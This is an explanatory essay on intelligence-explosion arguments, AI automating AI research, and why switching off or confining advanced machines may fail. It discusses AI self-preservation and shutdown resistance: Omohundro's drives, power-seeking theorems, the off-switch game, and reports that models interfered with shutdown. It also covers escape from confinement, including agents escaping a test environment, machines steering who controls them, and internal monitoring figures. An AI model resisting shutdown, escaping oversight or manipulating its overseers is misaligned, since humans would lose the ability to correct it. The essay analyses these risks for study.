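Von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, and Vinge's 1993 essay popularized the term. According to Burden, Vinge relied heavily on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but said more about the consequences, including the "physical extinction of the human race" if nobody can prevent or confine the singularity. Vinge doubted that confinement would work.

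Vinge added a predicted date and a wider range of causes to Good's argument. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from a single computer, a large network of computers and their users, close links between people and machines, or improvements to the human brain. Any of these could set off the same runaway progress, so he did not need Good's assumption that engineers would build one superior machine.

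Vinge also argued that people cannot foresee what lies beyond the singularity, because the minds responsible would be greater than theirs. Julius Lukasiewicz had said much the same in 1974, adding that the temptation to speculate "seems irresistible". This partly conflicts with Vinge's warning, because if nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do, nobody can predict that they will destroy humanity. It is reasonable to conclude that extinction is one of several possibilities, which is still a serious concern. Vinge's essay made the explosion more vivid but did not strengthen the case for it, because it didn't say how much each improvement would help with the next.

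The futurist Ray Kurzweil later presented the singularity as good news and predicted it for 2045. He also expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. Burden calls this scepticism perfectly reasonable, since the idea still had neither a formal model nor observations to support it. But the comparison is more about some of the believers than the argument, and it does not show which of Good's steps is wrong.

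### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Improvement could feed on itself in two opposite ways. A better machine is a better researcher, which makes the next improvement easier. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which makes the next one harder. A simple equation shows how much depends on the balance between the two:

dI/dt = cIᵏ

Here I is the machine's intelligence, c sets the initial pace, and k sets how strongly current intelligence affects the rate of improvement. This is only an illustration, because nobody has a unit of intelligence or a measured value for k. If I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, the machine begins by improving at 10 per cent a year, whatever the value of k.

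| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With k = 0.5, the machine keeps improving, but its growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year to under 7 per cent by the tenth year. With k = 1, it keeps growing at 10 per cent a year, like money at compound interest. With k = 2, the growth rate rises with the machine's intelligence. That intelligence doubles in the first five years, doubles again in the next two and a half, and becomes infinite at year ten.

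The equation must fail before year ten, when its value becomes infinite, because it ignores that a computer has a finite number of parts, uses a finite amount of energy and needs time for every operation. The rise can still be fast. Suppose improvement gradually slows and stops at 1,000 times the starting level, with dI/dt = cI²(1 − I/1000). The machine still reaches 10 after about nine years and 100 just before the tenth, and takes only about five more weeks to reach 500. If the limit is 2 instead of 1,000, the machine can at most double its starting level. How far the limit is above human ability therefore matters much more than whether a limit exists, and nobody knows how far that is.

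Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than in any earlier science. Steady exponential growth would qualify if it were fast enough, so his definition does not require k to be above 1. He never predicted that progress would become infinite, though some critics believe they have refuted him by refuting that idea.

### What economists have added

Good's idea is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term Yudkowsky popularised. The term has become confusing because, according to a METR research note (2026), some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully automatic.

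*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term in its technical argument and examines "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more human researchers or chips. This is roughly the case in which k is greater than 1. The paper also replaces intelligence with something easier to measure, the efficiency of the algorithms used to train AI. If engineers can reach the same performance with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. By one measure, training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019.

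In their basic model, k is the sum of two parts:

k = s + a × b

The number *s* measures how a 1 per cent gain in efficiency affects the pace of further improvement if AI gives researchers no help. It is well below 1 in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research effort to keep up steady progress. The other part is the loop that interested Good, in which a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI systems *b* per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research on algorithms by *a* per cent.

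With invented values of s = 0.4, a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, k is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, so that a = 1, k rises to 1.2 and progress accelerates by itself. An explosion is therefore possible despite diminishing returns, but only if the loop is strong enough to overcome them. Good assumed that it would be when he wrote "unquestionably".

### Chips and experiments

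Even a cleverer researcher may not discover much without the means to run experiments, which in AI means a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 to train the final versions of its models. The rest went mainly on experiments. If automated researchers have a thousand promising ideas a day but only enough chips to test ten, the other 990 are of little use until more chips arrive.

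Chips may also limit the benefit of better algorithms. Algorithms have improved more at large scale than at small scale, so some discoveries may help only developers who can also afford bigger training runs. In an extreme case, capability would equal min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. Once A exceeded T, automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but the AI systems they produced would not improve without more training compute.

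There are good replies. Better algorithms get more out of the chips a company already has, and a more capable researcher could choose better experiments and so need fewer. A company that sells better AI can also spend the income on more chips. The link between algorithms and scale may exist partly because computing power was growing every year, which gave researchers little reason to look for methods that worked best without more of it.

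None of these replies removes the limit altogether. The economic feedback may be strong, but it is slower than a program rewriting its own code, because it takes time to make chips and build data centres. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Experiments also take time, and some have to follow others. Nobody can use the results of a two-month training run after a week. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes x times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

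1 / ((1 − p) + p/x)

Suppose programming takes up 60 per cent of a research project and waiting for experiments takes 40 per cent. If AI makes programming ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if programming becomes instantaneous, the project goes only 2.5 times as fast. AI might shorten the waiting too, for instance by finding small experiments that predict the results of large ones. That could help a great deal, but somebody would still have to run at least some large experiments to check the predictions.

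Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a similar reason. In a simple example, training a model requires two processes, each using half the computing power. AI quickly cuts the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred but cannot help with the other. The total falls by just under half, and further work on the improved process can save almost nothing. Someone watching mid-spurt might think that an explosion had begun.

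AI might also become excellent at algorithm research without improving nearly as much at other things. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but checking whether a plan for a hospital is wise takes much longer and involves people. Good's definition leaves out this possibility because it assumes a machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity from the start. A machine that was superhuman only at improving its own benchmark scores might transform mathematics and software but leave much of the economy as it was. It might also discover a general way of learning that worked everywhere else while raising those scores.

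### How much AI research AI does

Until recently nobody could test these ideas. By 2026 AI companies were using AI in almost every part of their research. According to *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on an expert workshop, some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming and may bring rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

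Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed figures. In September 2026 it introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "leads", one step below full autonomy, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

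The company reported these figures itself. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The rise from February to August is too large to dismiss easily, but bias in the model's judgement could affect the figure, and outsiders cannot yet check it.

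Leading a quarter of the work does not mean making progress a quarter faster, because the tasks Claude leads may not be the ones that were slowing progress. Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. An index of automation can rise a long way before there is any sign of the intelligence explosion Good predicted.

*Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, November 2026) describes newer figures from a stock-market filing by Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The filing describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development".

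This is also self-reported, in a document meant for investors. A company has legal reasons not to give false numbers in such a filing, but it also has good reason to choose impressive ones. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research. A study of Anthropic's own workforce says that more code is not necessarily better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The filing also says that the value of Claude's work inside the company, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. That figure measures an input to the research, so if progress did not speed up nearly as much, that may be a sign of diminishing returns.

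Amdahl's law is already visible at Anthropic. Claude is writing more code, which people have to review, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that these reviews have become the bottleneck. By August, employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, these agents spent about 80 per cent of each session waiting for a person to respond. One engineer in the study complained of "an army of Claudes", all needing attention.

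The time machines spend waiting for human approval supports both sides. As the sceptics expect, a shortage of human attention can hold back very fast machines. The waiting also shows how much faster the work could go if a company stopped requiring a person to approve each step, and competition gives companies a reason to do so.

Outside tests give a less dramatic picture. METR studied a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already much improved program and let them spend up to $10,000 each, but they made only small contributions. The estimate of human effort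 is very uncertain, and the AI models started after people had made the easy improvements. However, an automated researcher in an intelligence explosion would also start each step with the easy improvements already made.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available numbers to make a rough estimate of whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their reasoning goes as follows:

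- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. So 1 per cent more effort brings about 1 per cent more efficiency in the long run.
- A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the index.
- To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must increase effective research effort by at least 1 per cent.
- A whole point must therefore increase it by about 15 per cent.

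The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 per cent a point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and programming is only part of research, so the true value may be lower still.

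Such surveys warrant caution. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on an earlier survey of staff, and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

The 9 per cent is also an average over the whole period, and the effect seems to be growing. If the first eight points made researchers only about 10 per cent more productive and the last eight made them 3.6 times as productive, the total would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 17 per cent a point, above the 15 per cent threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but because it is possible, an average below the threshold doesn't show whether the loop is self-sustaining today or will be next year. OpenAI reported in July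 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The economists take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers.

A note for METR lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, from a lack of data to a lack of chips. Its two authors do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That leaves room for Good's prediction, but they replace his "unquestionably" with a number that can be measured and may eventually prove too small.

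Human supervision is under strain even at the present speed. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions. An automated monitor checked actions before the agents carried them out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to a person.

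## Why switching off or confining a machine may fail

Alan Turing raised the obvious response to a dangerous machine, switching it off, in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He supposed that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then they should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote the remark in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and ask how hard it would be to switch such machines off.

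Turing himself didn't ask that, and he left others to work out who would be holding the switch. He was talking about human pride and assumed, for the sake of argument, that the switch would work. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* interprets the remark as mockery of people frightened of the new electronic brains. In the next sentence Turing does compare the threat from machines to the chance of pigs or rats superseding us, which sounds like a joke. But he went on to say that the danger from machines was much closer than the one from pigs. The article also relies on his mention of Butler's *Erewhon*, which comes from his other broadcast that year.

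### Good's operators

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, I. J. Good (1970) called for an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He also replied, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, to people who wanted to stand ready to cut off its power. The machine in his scenario recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well, and selects older men who will not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

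The early steps in Good's account are convincing because each would look like sensible management. Any employer might want experienced, well-paid operators for an important machine, and even loyal operators might see no reason to make a fuss if they were comfortable enough. The later steps are much less convincing, because a machine that can have people executed must already control the police and the courts, and Good doesn't explain how it gained that control.

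Giving a machine no say in choosing the people who can switch it off would block the plan as Good describes it, but the rule might be hard to keep in an organisation that used the machine's advice on hiring, pay and training everywhere else. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

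### HAL and P-1

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL has orders to give the astronauts accurate information but hide the true purpose of their mission. Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, quotes an early screenplay by Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke in which Mission Control blames an "incompatible conflict" between HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie". The finished film is less explicit. After HAL reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find, two of them shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL cannot hear them, to discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips through the window and then begins killing the crew.

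The conflict in HAL's orders may explain why it malfunctions, but the plan to disconnect it is a much better explanation for the deaths. HAL tells Dave Bowman, the survivor, that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. HAL can reach that conclusion without hating the crew, which is why Rojas considers HAL a more useful warning than Skynet. HAL's designers also made it easier for HAL to kill the crew by giving it control of both the doors and the life support for those who were asleep.

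Bowman can shut HAL down because HAL is in one place. He gets back into the ship, climbs into the room that holds HAL's memory and pulls out the modules one at a time. The program in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* is not confined to one place. As *AI Risk & Opportunity* summarises the novel, P-1 first learns to break into computers and spread through them. It then finds ways to make itself more intelligent, gathers resources, and learns to fake its own death so that it can grow in secret before it turns on people.

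P-1's faked death is cleverer than anything HAL does. HAL's crew know where the switch is and have to fight their way to it, but people who think they have deleted a program will not look for it. A single surviving copy could also undo the work of erasing the rest. Hiding a copy would be harder for a large modern AI model than it was for P-1, because the model needs a lot of memory and specialised chips to run at a useful speed, and their owner might notice someone else using them.

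### Vinge's prisoner

In his 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge argued against relying on confinement to keep a machine from spreading. He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who thought people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of your own time, he says, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

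If a machine thinks a million times faster than its keepers, it has the equivalent of about 114 years to think while they hold a one-hour meeting. It has almost a year while a keeper spends thirty seconds typing a question.

Speed alone may not achieve much, however, as Vinge points out. He doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years. He also thinks that a mind as clever as a person's but much faster would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Two weeks would be about 38,000 years for the prisoner, so his guess seems fair. A prisoner also needs facts about its keepers. It could spend a century planning how to persuade them, but it would still have to wait for a slow human reply to learn whether the plan had worked.

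The keepers can also pause the computer between questions, so that the machine gets no extra years. An ordinary chatbot already works much like this, because it computes only while it is producing an answer.

The stronger part of Vinge's argument concerns the machine's advice and does not depend on the machine thinking a million times faster than people. People build such a machine to act on its answers, and every answer they act on changes something in the outside world. They are fairly safe only where they can check the advice, as with the advice Good hoped to get from a docile machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a similar dilemma from Cade, who wrote in 1966 about machines that advise governments. A government that restricts the information its machine receives gets worse decisions from it, and one that lifts every restriction has handed the country over to the machine. A government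 can choose something in between, but each restriction it lifts brings an immediate benefit and a risk that is hard to see.

Vinge thought built-in rules would have the same problem, since any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less capable than one without them. Confinement can also fail for more ordinary reasons than a brilliant escape plan. According to Rojas, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting software vulnerabilities.

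### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

HAL, P-1 and Vinge's prisoner all act as if they want to be free or to keep running. A sceptic can fairly ask why a machine would want that if nobody had programmed it to. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher in California, gave an influential answer in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even systems with harmless goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", rather than instincts.

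Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in his 2012 paper on the superintelligent will. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money. Bostrom's examples were survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Put as a series of steps, the argument is:

1. An AI system has a final goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
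2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. This is true "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", in Bostrom's words.
4. A sufficiently intelligent system will recognise this and be able to act on it.
5. So intelligent systems with very different goals are likely to protect themselves and to gather resources.

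Suppose a robot delivering a parcel will succeed 90 per cent of the time if nobody interferes. A 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way reduces its chance of success to 72 per cent. The robot can block the switch first, but this takes time and lowers its chance of success from 90 to 89 per cent. If its only goal is to deliver the parcel, it will block the switch, because 89 is more than 72. The calculation would be the same if it were collecting litter or fetching coffee. Stuart Russell has made the point that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat his example.

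The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue power. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Hardly any humans want to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing.

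This is a good objection to step five, which follows only if nothing else the system values outweighs the advantage. The parcel robot blocks its switch because it has no goal in the example besides the parcel. How developers train a real system would determine whether it had scruples like Thorstad's and whether they were strong enough. But a machine can prevent its owner from switching it off without wanting world domination, as the parcel robot does.

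Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the thesis that they will, but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we cannot always tell which of its options would give it more power. For example, a ship gives more power than a farm to somebody who wants to travel, but less to somebody who wants to grow wheat. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. If he is right, it applies better to the machines that Good and Vinge imagined than to most of those in use today.

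### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Critics often suspect that people who expect machines to seek power are just imagining machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter with a proof. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions that move the agent between them. One of these states is shutdown, which the agent can never leave. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

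Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the library or in the garden. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to avoid it. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, and a different reward for each state, shutdown would be best in only one assignment out of a hundred. The agent has no fear of death. It usually avoids shutdown because most assignments put the highest reward elsewhere.

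The theorem extends this kind of counting to much more complicated environments. It shows that for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a shutdown state if there are enough other states to end up in. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can either die or survive to reach thousands of other situations, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's actual score.

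Turner and colleagues also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve many different goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, with the reward at each later step multiplied by a further factor of γ. R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot change. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction converts the total into an amount per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has a power of 1/2, because it can only get the reward for being shut down, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

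The proof is sound, but it covers only optimal policies in finite models where the agent can fully see the current state. In real tasks, an agent usually sees only part of the situation, and trained systems are rarely optimal. "Most" refers to the number of ways to rearrange the rewards, not to a probability, and developers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that one without bad incentives may be hard to find.

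Thorstad shows that this argument depends heavily on how states are counted. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. In the example with the library and the garden, 98 such states would give Dreamland the highest reward in 98 per cent of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now go to Dreamland. If this seems absurd, because any sensible agent would regard counting sheep as much the same as being off, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would choose.

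His simpler and probably more important objection is that an agent that values shutdown most will switch itself off, even if most rearrangements of its values would have kept it running. The theorem would help predict an agent's behaviour only if training were about as likely to produce one arrangement as another, and nobody has shown that. The theorem also does not prove that a machine would harm people to stay on. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's counterargument that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

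The theorem still shows that avoiding shutdown can be the best policy for an agent with no survival instinct, so the argument does not depend on imagining the machine as a person, as critics first suspected.

Later papers try to extend the argument from optimal agents to trained ones. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents are close to optimal. They show that a tendency to seek power can arise in any decision-making process that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training and assume that it learns one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the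 agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. This is closer to real training, but it still depends on an assumption about which goals training tends to produce, which is what people most need to find out.

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. A rival explanation is that their instructions were ambiguous, so the models may have put finishing the task first. If so, they resemble HAL more than P-1, and clearer orders should solve much of the problem. Some of it would remain, because people often give unclear orders, especially in a hurry. A safe machine would have to let people stop it even when it is unclear which order takes priority.

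### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how a machine could be given an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing human oversight, switch itself off, or defer. If it defers, it tells a human what it plans to do and waits for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

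Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Its options compare as follows:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who knows which is true is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

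So the robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't, rather than out of any special respect for human authority. It can learn from the human's decision whether to switch it off. If the switch tripped at random, for instance because of lightning, the robot would learn nothing from it, and a robot that expected its action to be good would do better to protect itself.

Deferring has no advantage if the robot is certain what the action is worth. If it is sure the value is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the human will stop it by mistake, deferring is worth only 9, so the robot does better to disable the switch.

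Human error matters even when the robot is unsure. Let p be the chance that the action is good and e the chance that the human makes the wrong decision. Deferring is then worth

10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

The last column of the table gives the error rate at which deferring stops being the best choice. The robot would then switch itself off in the first row and go ahead without asking in the others.

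| Chance the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 60 per cent sure will defer even to a fairly poor judge, but one that is 99 per cent sure will not defer to a human who is wrong one time in twenty. This is a problem because developers want a machine to become more confident about what people want as it learns. Disabling the switch may do little harm if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot that is confident and wrong will disable it exactly when people need it.

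Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a button that stops the car. But a superintelligence might regard all its users as toddlers. Even if they were like toddlers compared with it, it could still be wrong about what they wanted.

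The original paper worked out the effect of human error only for particular mathematical descriptions of the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls those descriptions unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The robot's choice depends on just five statistics. This solution is more general, but it does not help to build a robot with the right kind of uncertainty.

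The game's bigger assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. A paperclip maximiser might be very uncertain about what people want, but their wishes would have no bearing on its goal, so their decision to switch it off would give it no useful information. The game shows how a machine that already has roughly the right goal could remain correctable. That is valuable because Sledge's humanoids had a fairly good goal, but nobody could correct it.

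Under Good's scheme for choosing operators, a robot of the kind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe would have good reason to recommend somebody willing to say no. If an operator approves everything, deferring is worth no more than acting at once, which scores −2 in the original example, so the robot's best choice would be to switch itself off for 0. The robot would therefore lose 6 points by swapping a well-informed operator for a compliant one.

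## Competition between rivals, and proposals to stop

A developer who wants a machine that won't interfere with its off switch needs time to build and test one, and a rival who skips that work may finish first. Several early writers thought this pressure would lead people to go ahead despite seeing the danger, for fear of what somebody else would do.

### Two warnings from 1966

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer for sensible reasons. Colossus cannot panic or lose its temper, no nervous officer can start a war by mistake, and its builders have sealed it off from saboteurs. Soon after they switch it on, it reports that another machine like it exists. The Soviet Union has secretly built its own, called Guardian.

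The two computers ask for a link and soon exchange mathematics that their makers cannot follow. When the leaders cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the leaders restore it. The computers then act as one, and Colossus announces that it will rule the world and end war for those who obey it.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* summarises Jones's novel as an arms race in which one computer improves itself until it can take control. That leaves out the merger of the two computers, the cleverest part of the plot. Each government worries about the other's machine, but neither considers how the two machines might deal with each other. Both machines were built to protect their countries from attack, and by merging they remove the most likely attacker. Jones hardly explains how a missile computer became so intelligent, but he easily explains its power, because people gave it control of the missiles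 before anything went wrong.

Cade's non-fiction argument of the same year relies on competition between countries rather than a secret merger. He argued that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort, so a country that built one would use it fully, including for its most important decisions. A country led by such an intelligence would soon dominate the world. He concluded that somebody would therefore build one, and if the West held back, he expected countries "more accustomed to iron dictatorships" to go ahead. The other major nations would then have to accept "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to the countries that had them. He thought this would end with one supreme authority over the whole earth.

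This trap can work even if every leader sees where it leads. But Cade is too quick to conclude that good decisions lead to world domination. A government with brilliant advice still needs factories, soldiers and time, and its rivals can copy some of what it does. He also assumes that foreign domination is worse than rule by your own machine. A government that thought them equally bad would have no reason to hurry. Most governments would probably prefer their own machine, if only because they would expect to keep some control over it.

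### A computer that only wants to finish the game

The film *WarGames* (1983) opens with a test in which many American missile officers, believing their launch orders are real, fail to turn their keys. Officials decide that people are too unreliable and replace them with a computer that constantly plays war games. David Lightman, a teenager looking for new video games, connects to it by telephone and chooses "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer displays an imaginary Soviet attack on the screens at the air-defence command, then starts working out the real launch codes in order to finish the game, not to rule anybody.

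In the film *WarGames* (1983), some missile officers' reluctance to launch is an unplanned safeguard. The military treats it as a defect, because deterrence works only if the enemy believes that the missiles will fly, and replaces the officers with a computer. The computer is dangerous without being hostile. It doesn't distinguish a game from a war, and the generals nearly retaliate because they believe the simulated attack on their screens is real.

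In *WarGames* (1983), David Lightman prevents a nuclear war by getting the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself. It then simulates every possible nuclear war and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". This is good advice about nuclear war, which both sides lose, but it is less useful for a race to build AI, because the competitors believe that somebody can win.

### Vinge and Joy on giving up a technology

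Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge had read stories about such laws. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), for example, a religious commandment forbids machines that imitate the human mind. Vinge also expected competition to favour machines without built-in safety rules.

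This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but it does not fit the case Vinge describes. If every government is in deadly fear, the "someone else" has to be a government that cheats or a group that hides from all of them. Their chances depend on how easily they can build the machine in secret. The largest AI models of 2026 need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But the computing power needed to match a given model falls as algorithms improve, so a ban would become harder to enforce every year.

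Samuel Butler had called for the destruction of every machine. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a narrower proposal in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000). He argued for relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things from individual molecules). This would require people to limit their pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". Joy worried that the products of all three fields might copy themselves, and that people might need only knowledge to make them.

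Joy considered two alternatives. People could leave the earth, but most would be left behind. They could also build shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, but such a powerful shield might attack the living world.

His best precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons before the international convention of 1972, without waiting for other countries. These weapons were hard to develop but easy to copy, so the United States was safer if nobody developed them. This reverses Cade's reasoning, because a country that develops a weapon first may only be doing the work for its enemies. The same could be true of an AI model that a rival can steal.

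The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than it looks. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret bioweapons programme. The United States gave up little because it kept its nuclear weapons, whereas an AI company would give up its main product.

Joy recognized some of these difficulties. Atomic tests leave radioactivity that other countries can measure, and governments could keep most weapons research apart from civilian work, but the new technologies, he wrote, were "being developed almost exclusively by corporate enterprises". He expected that inspectors would have to enter private companies on an unprecedented scale, and that people would strongly resist to protect their privacy and trade secrets. He hoped that new protection for intellectual property would make inspection acceptable, and that scientists and engineers would swear an ethical oath and report those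 who broke it.

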